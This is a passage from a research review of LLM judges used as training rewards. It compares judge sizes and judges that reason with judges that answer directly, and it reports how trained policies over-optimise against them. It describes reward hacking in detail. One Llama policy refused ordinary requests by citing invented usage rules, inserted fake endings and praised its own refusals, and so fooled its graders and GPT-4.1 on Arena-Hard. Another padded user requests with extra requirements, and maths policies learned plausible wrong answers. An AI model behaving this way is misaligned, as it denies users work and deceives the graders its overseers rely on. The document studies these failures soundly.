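Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is a setting of DPO, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas. The policy learns by following the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the model's weights change. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the gradients of the two losses differ by β times the gradient of Δ. The value of β is the same for every pair, but the gradient of Δ varies, so one wrong verdict may barely affect the policy while another pushes it a long way in a bad direction. The effects of several wrong verdicts add up if they push the same way. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every wrong verdict equally.

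Raychev and colleagues present this as a possible reason why static accuracy predicts training results poorly. They did not measure the gradients, so they can't say how much of their results it explains.

### Reading the Elo ratings

A judge that only picks winners gives no score to plot, so the researchers calculated Elo ratings, as chess federations do for players. The "players" here are the snapshots, and a game is a comparison of two stories written for the same prompt. If two snapshots have ratings R₁ and R₂, the model behind the ratings gives the first one this chance of winning:

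chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best account for all recorded wins and losses. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the researchers fix one reference player at zero.

One grader's verdicts on one set of players form an arena, with its own ratings. If the training judge prefers a late snapshot to an early one in 95% of comparisons and the gold grader prefers it in 60%, the late snapshot leads by about 510 points in the training judge's ratings and about 70 in the gold grader's. Both graders rate the late snapshot higher. The training judge's curve is much steeper only because its verdicts are more one-sided, as expected when the policy is trained to win those verdicts.

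A reader can still check whether the two curves move in the same direction, and can compare policies with each other under one grader.

Gold ratings also depend on the set of players, even when the grader stays the same. With an answer-only judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the peak gold rating is 961 in an arena that compares trained judges with untrained ones and 1488 in the arena that contains all the main runs.

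### Larger judges and larger policies

The table gives gold ratings for answer-only judges, taken from the arena that includes all the main runs. The third column averages each run's five best snapshots, so one lucky result affects it less than it affects the peak.

| Judge size | Policy size | Average of five best | Peak | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 | 1488 | 420 |
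| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1513 | 1549 | 460 |
| 14 billion | 4 billion | 1630 | 1719 | 430 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1645 | 1736 | 450 |

With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, the peak gold rating kept rising as the judge grew to two and then three and a half times the policy's size. The peak was 231 points higher with the largest judge than with the 4-billion-parameter judge. If the Elo model holds, the gold grader would prefer stories from the higher peak to stories from the lower one in about 79% of comparisons. The two smallest judges, which are not in the table, gave worse results than any judge listed there.

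Raychev and colleagues found that a developer who already has a judge as large as the policy may still gain from a larger one. They reject the inference that judging stories is harder than writing them and so needs a bigger model, because parameter counts alone can't establish it.

The step from 4 to 8 billion parameters, which added 46 points to the average of the five best snapshots, is the least certain part of the sweep. When the researchers resampled the recorded wins and losses to estimate uncertainty for other gaps between these runs, the intervals were often about 100 points wide. Those intervals don't include variation between repeated training runs, and the sweep has only one run for each combination. The gain of 163 points from 4 to 14 billion parameters is easier to believe.

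The researchers also fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of each model's size. For answer-only judges, each doubling in judge size was associated with about 136 more points in the five-snapshot average. The runs in the table show a smaller gain of 163 points from 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is 1.8 doublings, or about 90 points per doubling. The gains were probably larger among the smaller judges, so a single slope may overstate the gain from another doubling. Raychev and colleagues describe their fits as summaries of a sparse set of runs and don't claim that they predict new ones.

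Enlarging the policy raised the peak gold rating even more. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 1013 for the smallest policy, 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter one and 1736 for the largest. The fitted gain was about 176 points per doubling of policy size. Larger models tend to write better stories anyway, so some of that advantage probably existed before training. A higher peak therefore doesn't by itself show that a larger policy gained more from the judge.

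In these runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge averaged 1645, while a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge averaged 1513. Both pairs total 12 billion parameters, but total parameters are a poor guide to cost because a developer pays for the judge only during training and for the policy every time someone uses it. A large judge with a small policy can therefore still be the cheaper way to reach a given quality.

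Training the judge on gold labels also raised the peak score substantially. In the arena comparing trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the untrained answer-only judge peaked at 476, and the policy trained with the gold-trained version of that judge peaked at 961. That gap is about twice the gap between the peaks for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges.

A high gold rating in this study doesn't necessarily mean varied or original writing. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the peak snapshot of the run with a judge and policy of 4 billion parameters each had the same opening line. The gold grader is given only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, so it can't detect repetition across prompts that a person reading twenty of the stories would notice at once.

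### Where the sweeps agree and differ

In both studies, larger answer-only judges led to higher gold peaks. The studies differ in task, verdict format, training algorithm and gold grader, so the benefit of size is unlikely to come from one unusual set-up. Liu and colleagues found the same ordering with a gold grader from another family, which makes it less likely that larger Qwen3 judges did better in the story experiments only because they have more in common with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gold grader. On school mathematics, where the gold score is based on the correct answer, Wang also found that policies fooled the larger judge within a model family to a lesser extent.

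The studies differ on what happens after the peak. All the answer-only policies of Liu and colleagues collapsed. Those of Raychev and colleagues finished, on average, only 60 points below their peak, so the gold grader would prefer the peak snapshot to the last one in about 59% of comparisons. Part of that drop comes from taking the highest of 47 noisy ratings as the peak. All the peaks in the table fall within the last 40 steps or so, which suggests that training stopped while the gold rating was still rising or had just levelled off.

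Judge size can't explain the difference between the two studies, because both include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained by an answer-only 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. That pairing gave the best result of any judge size in one study and led to severe reward hacking in the other.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation. A story policy trained on at most about 177,000 graded responses over its 460 steps, while the policies that collapsed trained on roughly a million or more. Online DPO also compares the policy with a frozen reference model throughout training, whereas Liu and colleagues made no such comparison in their main runs. Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts may have removed some of the judge's worst errors. A judge that compares two stories may also be harder to fool than one that scores a single response, although Liu and colleagues also saw severe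 reward hacking with an answer-only judge that compared pairs.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time across judge sizes. Raychev and colleagues continued some runs past step 460 but did not rate the later snapshots in the same arena as the earlier ones, so their sweep does not show whether a collapse would have occurred or whether a larger judge would have delayed it.

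## Judges that reason before scoring, and a gold judge that was fooled

A judge that reasons before its verdict usually agrees with the gold grader more often than one that answers straight away, but the two studies of judge size seem to disagree about whether it trains better policies. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with their larger reasoning judges kept gaining gold score, while answer-only judges led to collapse. Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges gave the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

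### Gold scores that kept rising

Liu and colleagues built reasoning judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and went no larger because of the cost. Training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, the judge learned to reproduce the reasoning that the gold grader, gpt-oss-120b, had written about each response, followed by its score. In the second, the judge trained with GRPO, writing eight assessments of the same response and earning a reward for each:

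reward = (81 − (judge's score − gold score)²) / 81

The 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. If the gold score is 7, a judge earns 1 for giving a 7, 0.99 for a 6 and 0.89 for a 4. An output with no valid score earns −1, so one malformed output accounts for most of the spread in its group's rewards. In practice, GRPO mainly improved the format, reducing the share of malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped or repeated themselves, from 5–10% after distillation to less than 1%.

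The policies started from the same three models as the answer-only experiments and trained for up to 1,200 steps. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores rose along with the training judge's scores, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly. The collapse seen with every answer-only judge didn't happen.

Reasoning alone did not produce this result. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with the answer-only judge of the same size, but their gold scores then fell too, though by less. Liu and colleagues also tried the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without any training on gold labels. It soon gave the policies high scores, but their gold scores improved very little.

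Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute, because they write an analysis of every response the policy produces. In a typical run, half of the 64 GPUs were used only to host the judge, and 1,200 steps took about five days.

### Stories judged with and without reasoning

Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone. Each judge read two stories, reasoned about them and chose one, and it earned a reward if the gold grader had chosen the same story. The answer-only judges learned from the same gold labels by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating the correct verdict. Because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

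On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold grader more often at every size. A majority vote over 5 or 16 verdicts improved their accuracy a little more, but the researchers used a single verdict for each ordering in policy training to save computation.

The ranking mostly reversed once policies trained against the judges. The table gives the peak gold Elo rating with the answer-only judge minus the peak with the reasoning judge.

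| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
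| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The count of seven out of eight is limited evidence. If neither type of judge were better, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time in eight independent settings, and these settings aren't independent, because four use the same pair of judges. The size of the leads is stronger evidence, since five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but as in the size sweep, the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

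One set of runs used a judge and a policy with 4 billion parameters each. In the arena that compares trained and untrained judges, the policy trained with the gold-trained reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same 140 steps, its rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1971. If the Elo model holds, the gold grader would prefer the step-320 stories to the final ones about 85% of the time. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961.

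When the judges were untrained, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 542, 66 points above the policy trained with the answer-only judge. Training the judges on gold labels raised the peak by about 260 points for the reasoning judge, roughly half the gain for the answer-only judge. At step 460, the untrained reasoning judge's policy led the trained reasoning judge's policy by 542 to 501, but ten steps earlier it had trailed by 414 to 577. The ratings moved too much in those ten steps to show which policy was better at the end.

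Gold ratings also fell further from their peak with reasoning judges, by an average of 130 points across the eight settings, compared with 60 for answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. This may be because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not test that.

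A larger reasoning judge didn't always help either. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and at 1451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 1402 over its five best snapshots, below the 1488 for a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. With answer-only judges, the larger policy had scored higher.

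### Where the judge's reasoning came from

Judge size can't explain why the studies disagree, because both tested reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The verdict format can't explain it either. When Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to compare two responses, as in the story experiments, they again found that the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with the gold grader, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking.

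A more likely cause is the source of the judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without distillation. Static agreement with the gold grader was 85.10 for the 4-billion-parameter judge and 85.99 for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 85.94 and 89.34 for the distilled versions. In policy training, the judges trained without distillation behaved like answer-only judges. The scores they gave kept rising, but the policies' gold scores did not stay high.

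The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues had the same kind of training as these two. They could not have copied the gold grader's reasoning, because that grader outputs only an answer. The researchers tried distilling reasoning from Qwen3-32B, the model they had fine-tuned to make the gold grader. This raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.0% to only 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The researchers therefore chose GRPO, and did not compare the two methods in policy training.

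The two studies' findings are compatible where their methods overlap. In both, policies could over-optimise against reasoning judges that were trained only on whether their verdicts were correct.

Such training can leave a judge's reasoning poor. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models comparing two responses often choose the one people preferred but justify the choice with a flawed critique. In maths problems, the same models almost never reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning. Bad reasoning is more likely to produce the right result in a comparison, where a guess is right half the time, than in a maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers. GRPO reinforces reasoning that leads to a correct verdict, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Raychev and colleagues hypothesise that their judges may have learned reasoning that supports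 the right verdict on human-written stories but becomes unreliable on a policy's output.

One remedy is to reward the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes comparing the judge's list of reasons with the reasons people gave. At each reason that matches a human one, the method calculates the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. For example, if people gave two reasons, and the first and third of the judge's three reasons match them, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The method multiplies this score by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong, so even a correct verdict gets no reward when none of the judge's reasons match.

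The reward for the story judges had another weakness. Raychev and colleagues meant to give a bonus to reasoning judges that chose the same story in both orders, but the bonus had almost no effect. It doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO then divided by the group's standard deviation, which had doubled too. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 0, 2 both become 1, −1, −1, 1. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a judge only if it was right in both orders, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on one benchmark. Since online DPO discards pairs with conflicting verdicts, inconsistency also affects which pairs the policy learns from. It is unclear how much this contributed to the results on stories.

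Two other differences between the studies may matter. The first is the format of the gold grader. The reasoning gold grader gave its highest scores to policies trained with reasoning judges, and the answer-only gold grader usually favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning has less influence on a judge's verdicts when the text is unfamiliar, so the verdicts revert to the preferences of the original model. An answer-only judge might then agree with an answer-only gold grader because they share the same preferences, and part of the lead of policies trained with answer-only judges would not reflect writing quality. They propose comparing the gold grader with the original 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on early and late policy stories. If the two agree more on the late stories, that would support the hypothesis.

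The other difference is the length of training. The story policies trained on far fewer graded responses than were needed to reach the steep rise Liu and colleagues observed. The story runs may therefore have ended before a similar rise could occur, but the algorithms and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### High agreement, different outcomes

Liu and colleagues also varied how much their judges reasoned. The gold grader, which can reason at low, medium or high effort, regraded the training responses at the two lower settings. They then trained 8-billion-parameter judges on this shorter reasoning, keeping only examples whose score matched the high-effort score so that the labels did not change.

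The table sets these judges beside the others. Length is the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the judge's reasoning.

| Judge | Source of reasoning | Length | Static agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None (answer-only) | – | 87.00 | Peaked, then collapsed |
| 8 billion | None (answer-only) | – | 87.83 | Peaked, then collapsed |
| 4 billion | GRPO only | Not reported | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
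| 8 billion | GRPO only | Not reported | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion | Gold grader, low effort | 43 | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8 billion | Gold grader, medium effort | 200 | 85.99 | Better than low effort, below high effort on average |
| 4 billion | Gold grader, high effort | Not reported | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion | Gold grader, high effort | 982 | 89.34 | Kept rising |

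Three judges in the table have agreement between 85.94 and 85.99. Policies trained against one had gold scores that kept rising, another led to plain reward hacking, and the third gave results in between. Both answer-only judges led to collapse, yet they had higher agreement than the 4-billion-parameter judge that produced the sustained rise. Choosing by static agreement would therefore have favoured them over that judge.

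Among the distilled judges, longer reasoning went with better results, and policies took longer to reach high scores from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one. But this comparison can't separate the length of the reasoning from its content, because high effort changes both. The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 instead of 164,000 or 165,000. Its agreement was lower than an answer-only judge's of the same size, so brief reasoning isn't necessarily better than none.

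Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its GRPO training and used each version to train a policy. They found a mismatch between the versions' accuracy and their value for training.

| Judge's GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold labels (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

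The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, despite being three points less accurate. Further training may have made the judge better at scoring human-written stories but worse at scoring the stories a policy writes. The policies in this test trained on 40,000 prompts instead of 90,000, and the published plot shows fitted curves, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

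There is also a mathematical reason why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart it places them. Their measure of this separation is the variance of the rewards among responses that the policy is likely to produce. For standard policy-gradient training, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows as

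(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses, whose true quality is 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It gets one pair in the wrong order, but its variance is about 0.2, roughly 3,000 times as large. The lower bound on training time is about 14 times as high with the perfectly accurate model. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate the typical responses of one policy well and give nearly equal scores to those of another, so the best reward model for training the first policy may be a poor one for the second.

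This theory describes slow learning, but the story policies improved quickly under reasoning judges and then got worse. The online DPO algorithm also received only the judges' choice between two stories, with no measure of how much better one was. Razin and colleagues' proof shows why accuracy can't be a complete measure of a training judge, but it probably doesn't explain why reasoning judges did worse than answer-only ones.

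Static tests are still of some use. Training on gold labels improved accuracy and gave higher gold peaks in both story-judge formats. On school mathematics, Wang found that policies tended to fool a judge less if the judge had separated right from wrong answers well on the policy's own starting responses. The tests become misleading when developers use them to choose between judges with similar scores or different training methods. For example, Whitehouse and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on their verdicts and reported their main results on five benchmarks of fixed response pairs. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 60.0 on one difficult benchmark, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning scored 46.0. Those scores can't show whether the judge would stay accurate on responses from a policy trained to maximise the judge's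 scores.

### What the policies had learned

The late rise in gold scores turned out to be reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused ordinary requests, claiming that a usage policy prohibited them, and made up a rule to match. It also inserted text that made the response appear to have ended, and then added comments praising the refusal as correct.

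In one published example, a user asked for an essay on personal habits, and the response was a refusal based on an invented rule. In its written reasoning, the gold grader treated the rule as real, judged the refusal correct and found nothing adversarial in it. It gave the response the maximum score of 9.

The gold grader's instructions included a warning about text designed to win a high score, and its original training had included resistance to instructions hidden in the material it reads, but neither was enough. Liu and colleagues then changed the format and structure of the grading prompt, added rules aimed at this strategy, and put rules in the system message, which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative. The gold grader still failed to detect the strategy.

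This also affects how to interpret the benefit of distillation. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs supervision of its reasoning as well as its verdicts, and copying the gold grader's reasoning may well help a judge assess unfamiliar responses. But the judge may also inherit the gold grader's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the gold grader. A judge trained only on verdicts would have more weaknesses that the gold grader doesn't share, and a policy that exploits those gets a lower gold score. Both explanations fit the curves, but under the second, distillation made the training judge a more faithful proxy without improving the policy's responses.

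The slow rise before step 700 may include real improvement. The published example comes from step 1,100, so it doesn't show when the refusals began or how good the earlier responses were.

### Success on a public benchmark

The strategy also worked on a grader not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, including software engineering and maths questions.

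They tested the policy described above, whose training judge scored one response at a time, and a second Llama-3.1-8B policy, whose 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared responses in pairs. The second policy's reward for each response was the share of the other seven responses in its group that it beat. Comparing all 28 pairs in each group made training take about six times as long.

The table gives the percentage scores. "Adjusted" scores use the benchmark's style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

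| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a scoring judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Policy trained with a comparing judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing, and both 8-billion-parameter policies scored above GPT-4.1 itself. Their adjusted scores were close to that of o3, a much stronger OpenAI model released in April 2025. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 36.4%.

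The policy trained with a judge that compares responses learned somewhat different tricks. It inserted many false signs that the text had ended and repeatedly praised its own response. It also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which made the competing response look incomplete. The policy still scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, where the benchmark tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses.

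Arena-Hard-V2 differs from the training set-up in its prompts, its judge and, for the first policy, the form of the verdict, so the strategies are not specific to one grading prompt. They may still be less general than the scores suggest, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the starting models.

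A rising gold score therefore does not prove that quality is rising. The proxy, the gold grader and a public benchmark all gave high scores to a policy that refused to do what users asked. These runs would not count as over-optimisation, because the gold score did not fall. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses.

### Checking the story results with another judge

The comparison between answer-only and reasoning judges on stories also depends on a gold grader that might be wrong. Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a larger answer-only model. They took the peak snapshots from two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and had this model compare stories from the answer-only and reasoning runs on 40 prompts per setting. They instructed it to consider prompt-following, coherence, specificity, originality and writing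 quality, and not to favour length.

| Judge used in training | Wins for the answer-only policy | Win rate | 95% interval | Win rate implied by gold Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17 of 40 | 42.5% | 28.5–57.8% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 | 52.5% | 41.7–63.1% | 75% |

The last column converts the gold grader's peak ratings into expected win rates. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive, since two equally good sets of stories could easily produce 42 wins out of 80. The result is still evidence against a lead as large as the gold ratings imply, because even the top of the combined interval is well below 75%. Some shrinkage is normal, though, because the researchers chose the snapshots that the first gold grader rated highest. A second judge with somewhat different criteria would bring the win rate closer to 50% even if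 the advantage were real.

The new judge also comes from the Qwen3 family, so the check can't rule out a bias that family shares. It judged each pair in only one order, and human readers have not compared the two sets of stories.

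## Judges tested against known answers

The policy that invented usage rules fooled several LLM graders, but checking its responses against an answer key would have exposed the errors. In experiments on school mathematics and factual questions, researchers use an LLM judge's scores as the reward and measure accuracy against the known answers. In most of these experiments the judge is reference-free, meaning it is given the question and the response but not the correct answer.

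### Why a reference-free judge rewards plausibility

In one of Wang's problems, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters gave this solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

With the answer key, a judge only has to compare two answers, such as 31 and 41. A judge without it has to solve the problem itself or go by how much the solution looks like a correct one. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no immediately, so they had little opportunity to redo the calculations. A wrong solution that looks right then earns as much reward as a correct one, and a weak policy may produce convincing solutions more easily than correct ones.

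*ExpRL* (2026) compared judges with and without a correct reference solution. On maths and science questions, judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all graded less reliably without one. On programming tasks the reference made almost no difference, perhaps because the problem and the code are often enough to judge whether a program would work.

### Rising acceptance, flat accuracy

In each round of Zhou's experiments, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Most experiments ran for two rounds. Zhou switched off the model's thinking mode to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept.

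The rise in acceptance from 0.716 to 0.938 is for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs on 1,319 test problems. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The acceptance rate has two parts:

acceptance = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Since 20.9% of answers were correct, its overall acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Accuracy hardly changed during training and the judge already accepted nearly all correct answers, so the rise in acceptance had to come from wrong answers, about nine in ten of which the judge accepted by the end.

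Zhou repeated the experiment with other model sizes on 128 test problems and measured false-positive rates using the untrained version of each model as the judge.

| Model size | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.320 | 0.331 |
| 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.422 | 0.391 |

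The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest before training and the most lenient afterwards. The runs with larger judges also used larger policies, so they can't show the effect of a larger judge on a given policy.

In a control experiment, DPO favoured answers that exactly matched the correct one. This raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between acceptance and accuracy by less than 0.01. With the same algorithm and data, training on the judge's verdicts instead raised acceptance by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. The inflated acceptance therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

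The policy had learned more than the quirks of one judge. Zhou had other models grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The figures below come from the most conservative of the three runs.

| Judge | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
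| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma (all must accept) | 0.44 | 0.55 |

When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. If every judge favours answers that look plausible, a more plausible wrong answer is more likely to pass all of them, so requiring unanimity offers limited protection.

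A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers the policy gets wrong. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.086. The gap of 0.74 in the main experiment was possible only because Zhou held accuracy near 20%, on problems the same model solves 93% of the time when it can reason first. Developers rarely restrict a policy this way, but they do train on problems that a policy mostly gets wrong.

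The inflation doesn't always occur. Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. The acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and the acceptance rate did not rise in the other two.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou's judge, Qwen3-4B, could solve most of the problems on which it misjudged answers. Even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, it accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, although the policy's answer was visible throughout. Zhou concludes that a finished answer anchors the judge, which then fails to use its own ability to solve the problem.

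A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. Under the recompute prompt, the false-positive rate was 72%, about ten times that limit.

Having the judge answer first also worked when its verdicts were used as the training reward. Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

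Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge could write up to 2,048 tokens when solving a problem itself but only 256 when grading a finished answer. The method also needs a judge capable of solving the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges choose among 16 candidate programs, then measuring how far the share of chosen programs the judge accepted exceeded the share that passed the tests. Answering first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. Essays and advice usually have no single final answer to compare.

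### How far policies fooled different judges

Wang used separate models as policy and judge. He trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO. He paired them with eight judges from four model families, for 12 pairings in total, and ran each pairing two to four times. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang says he checked all the results.

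Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, then kept that threshold fixed. The judges still differed in how many wrong answers they accepted at the start, so he measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy exploited. He calls this the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. The fraction h is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 0.161 to 0.47, so h = 0.309/0.839, or about 0.37. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, it rose from 0.449 to 0.99, and h was about 0.98.

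The table gives the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau. It also gives each judge's AUC before training, which is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC depends on the policy as well as the judge, because each policy writes different answers.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
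|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | – | – | 0.702 | 0.98 |

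Within each family, the larger judge had a lower plateau, consistent with the results on open-ended tasks, but size predicts the plateau poorly across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2, which did no better than the Llama judge with 3 billion parameters.

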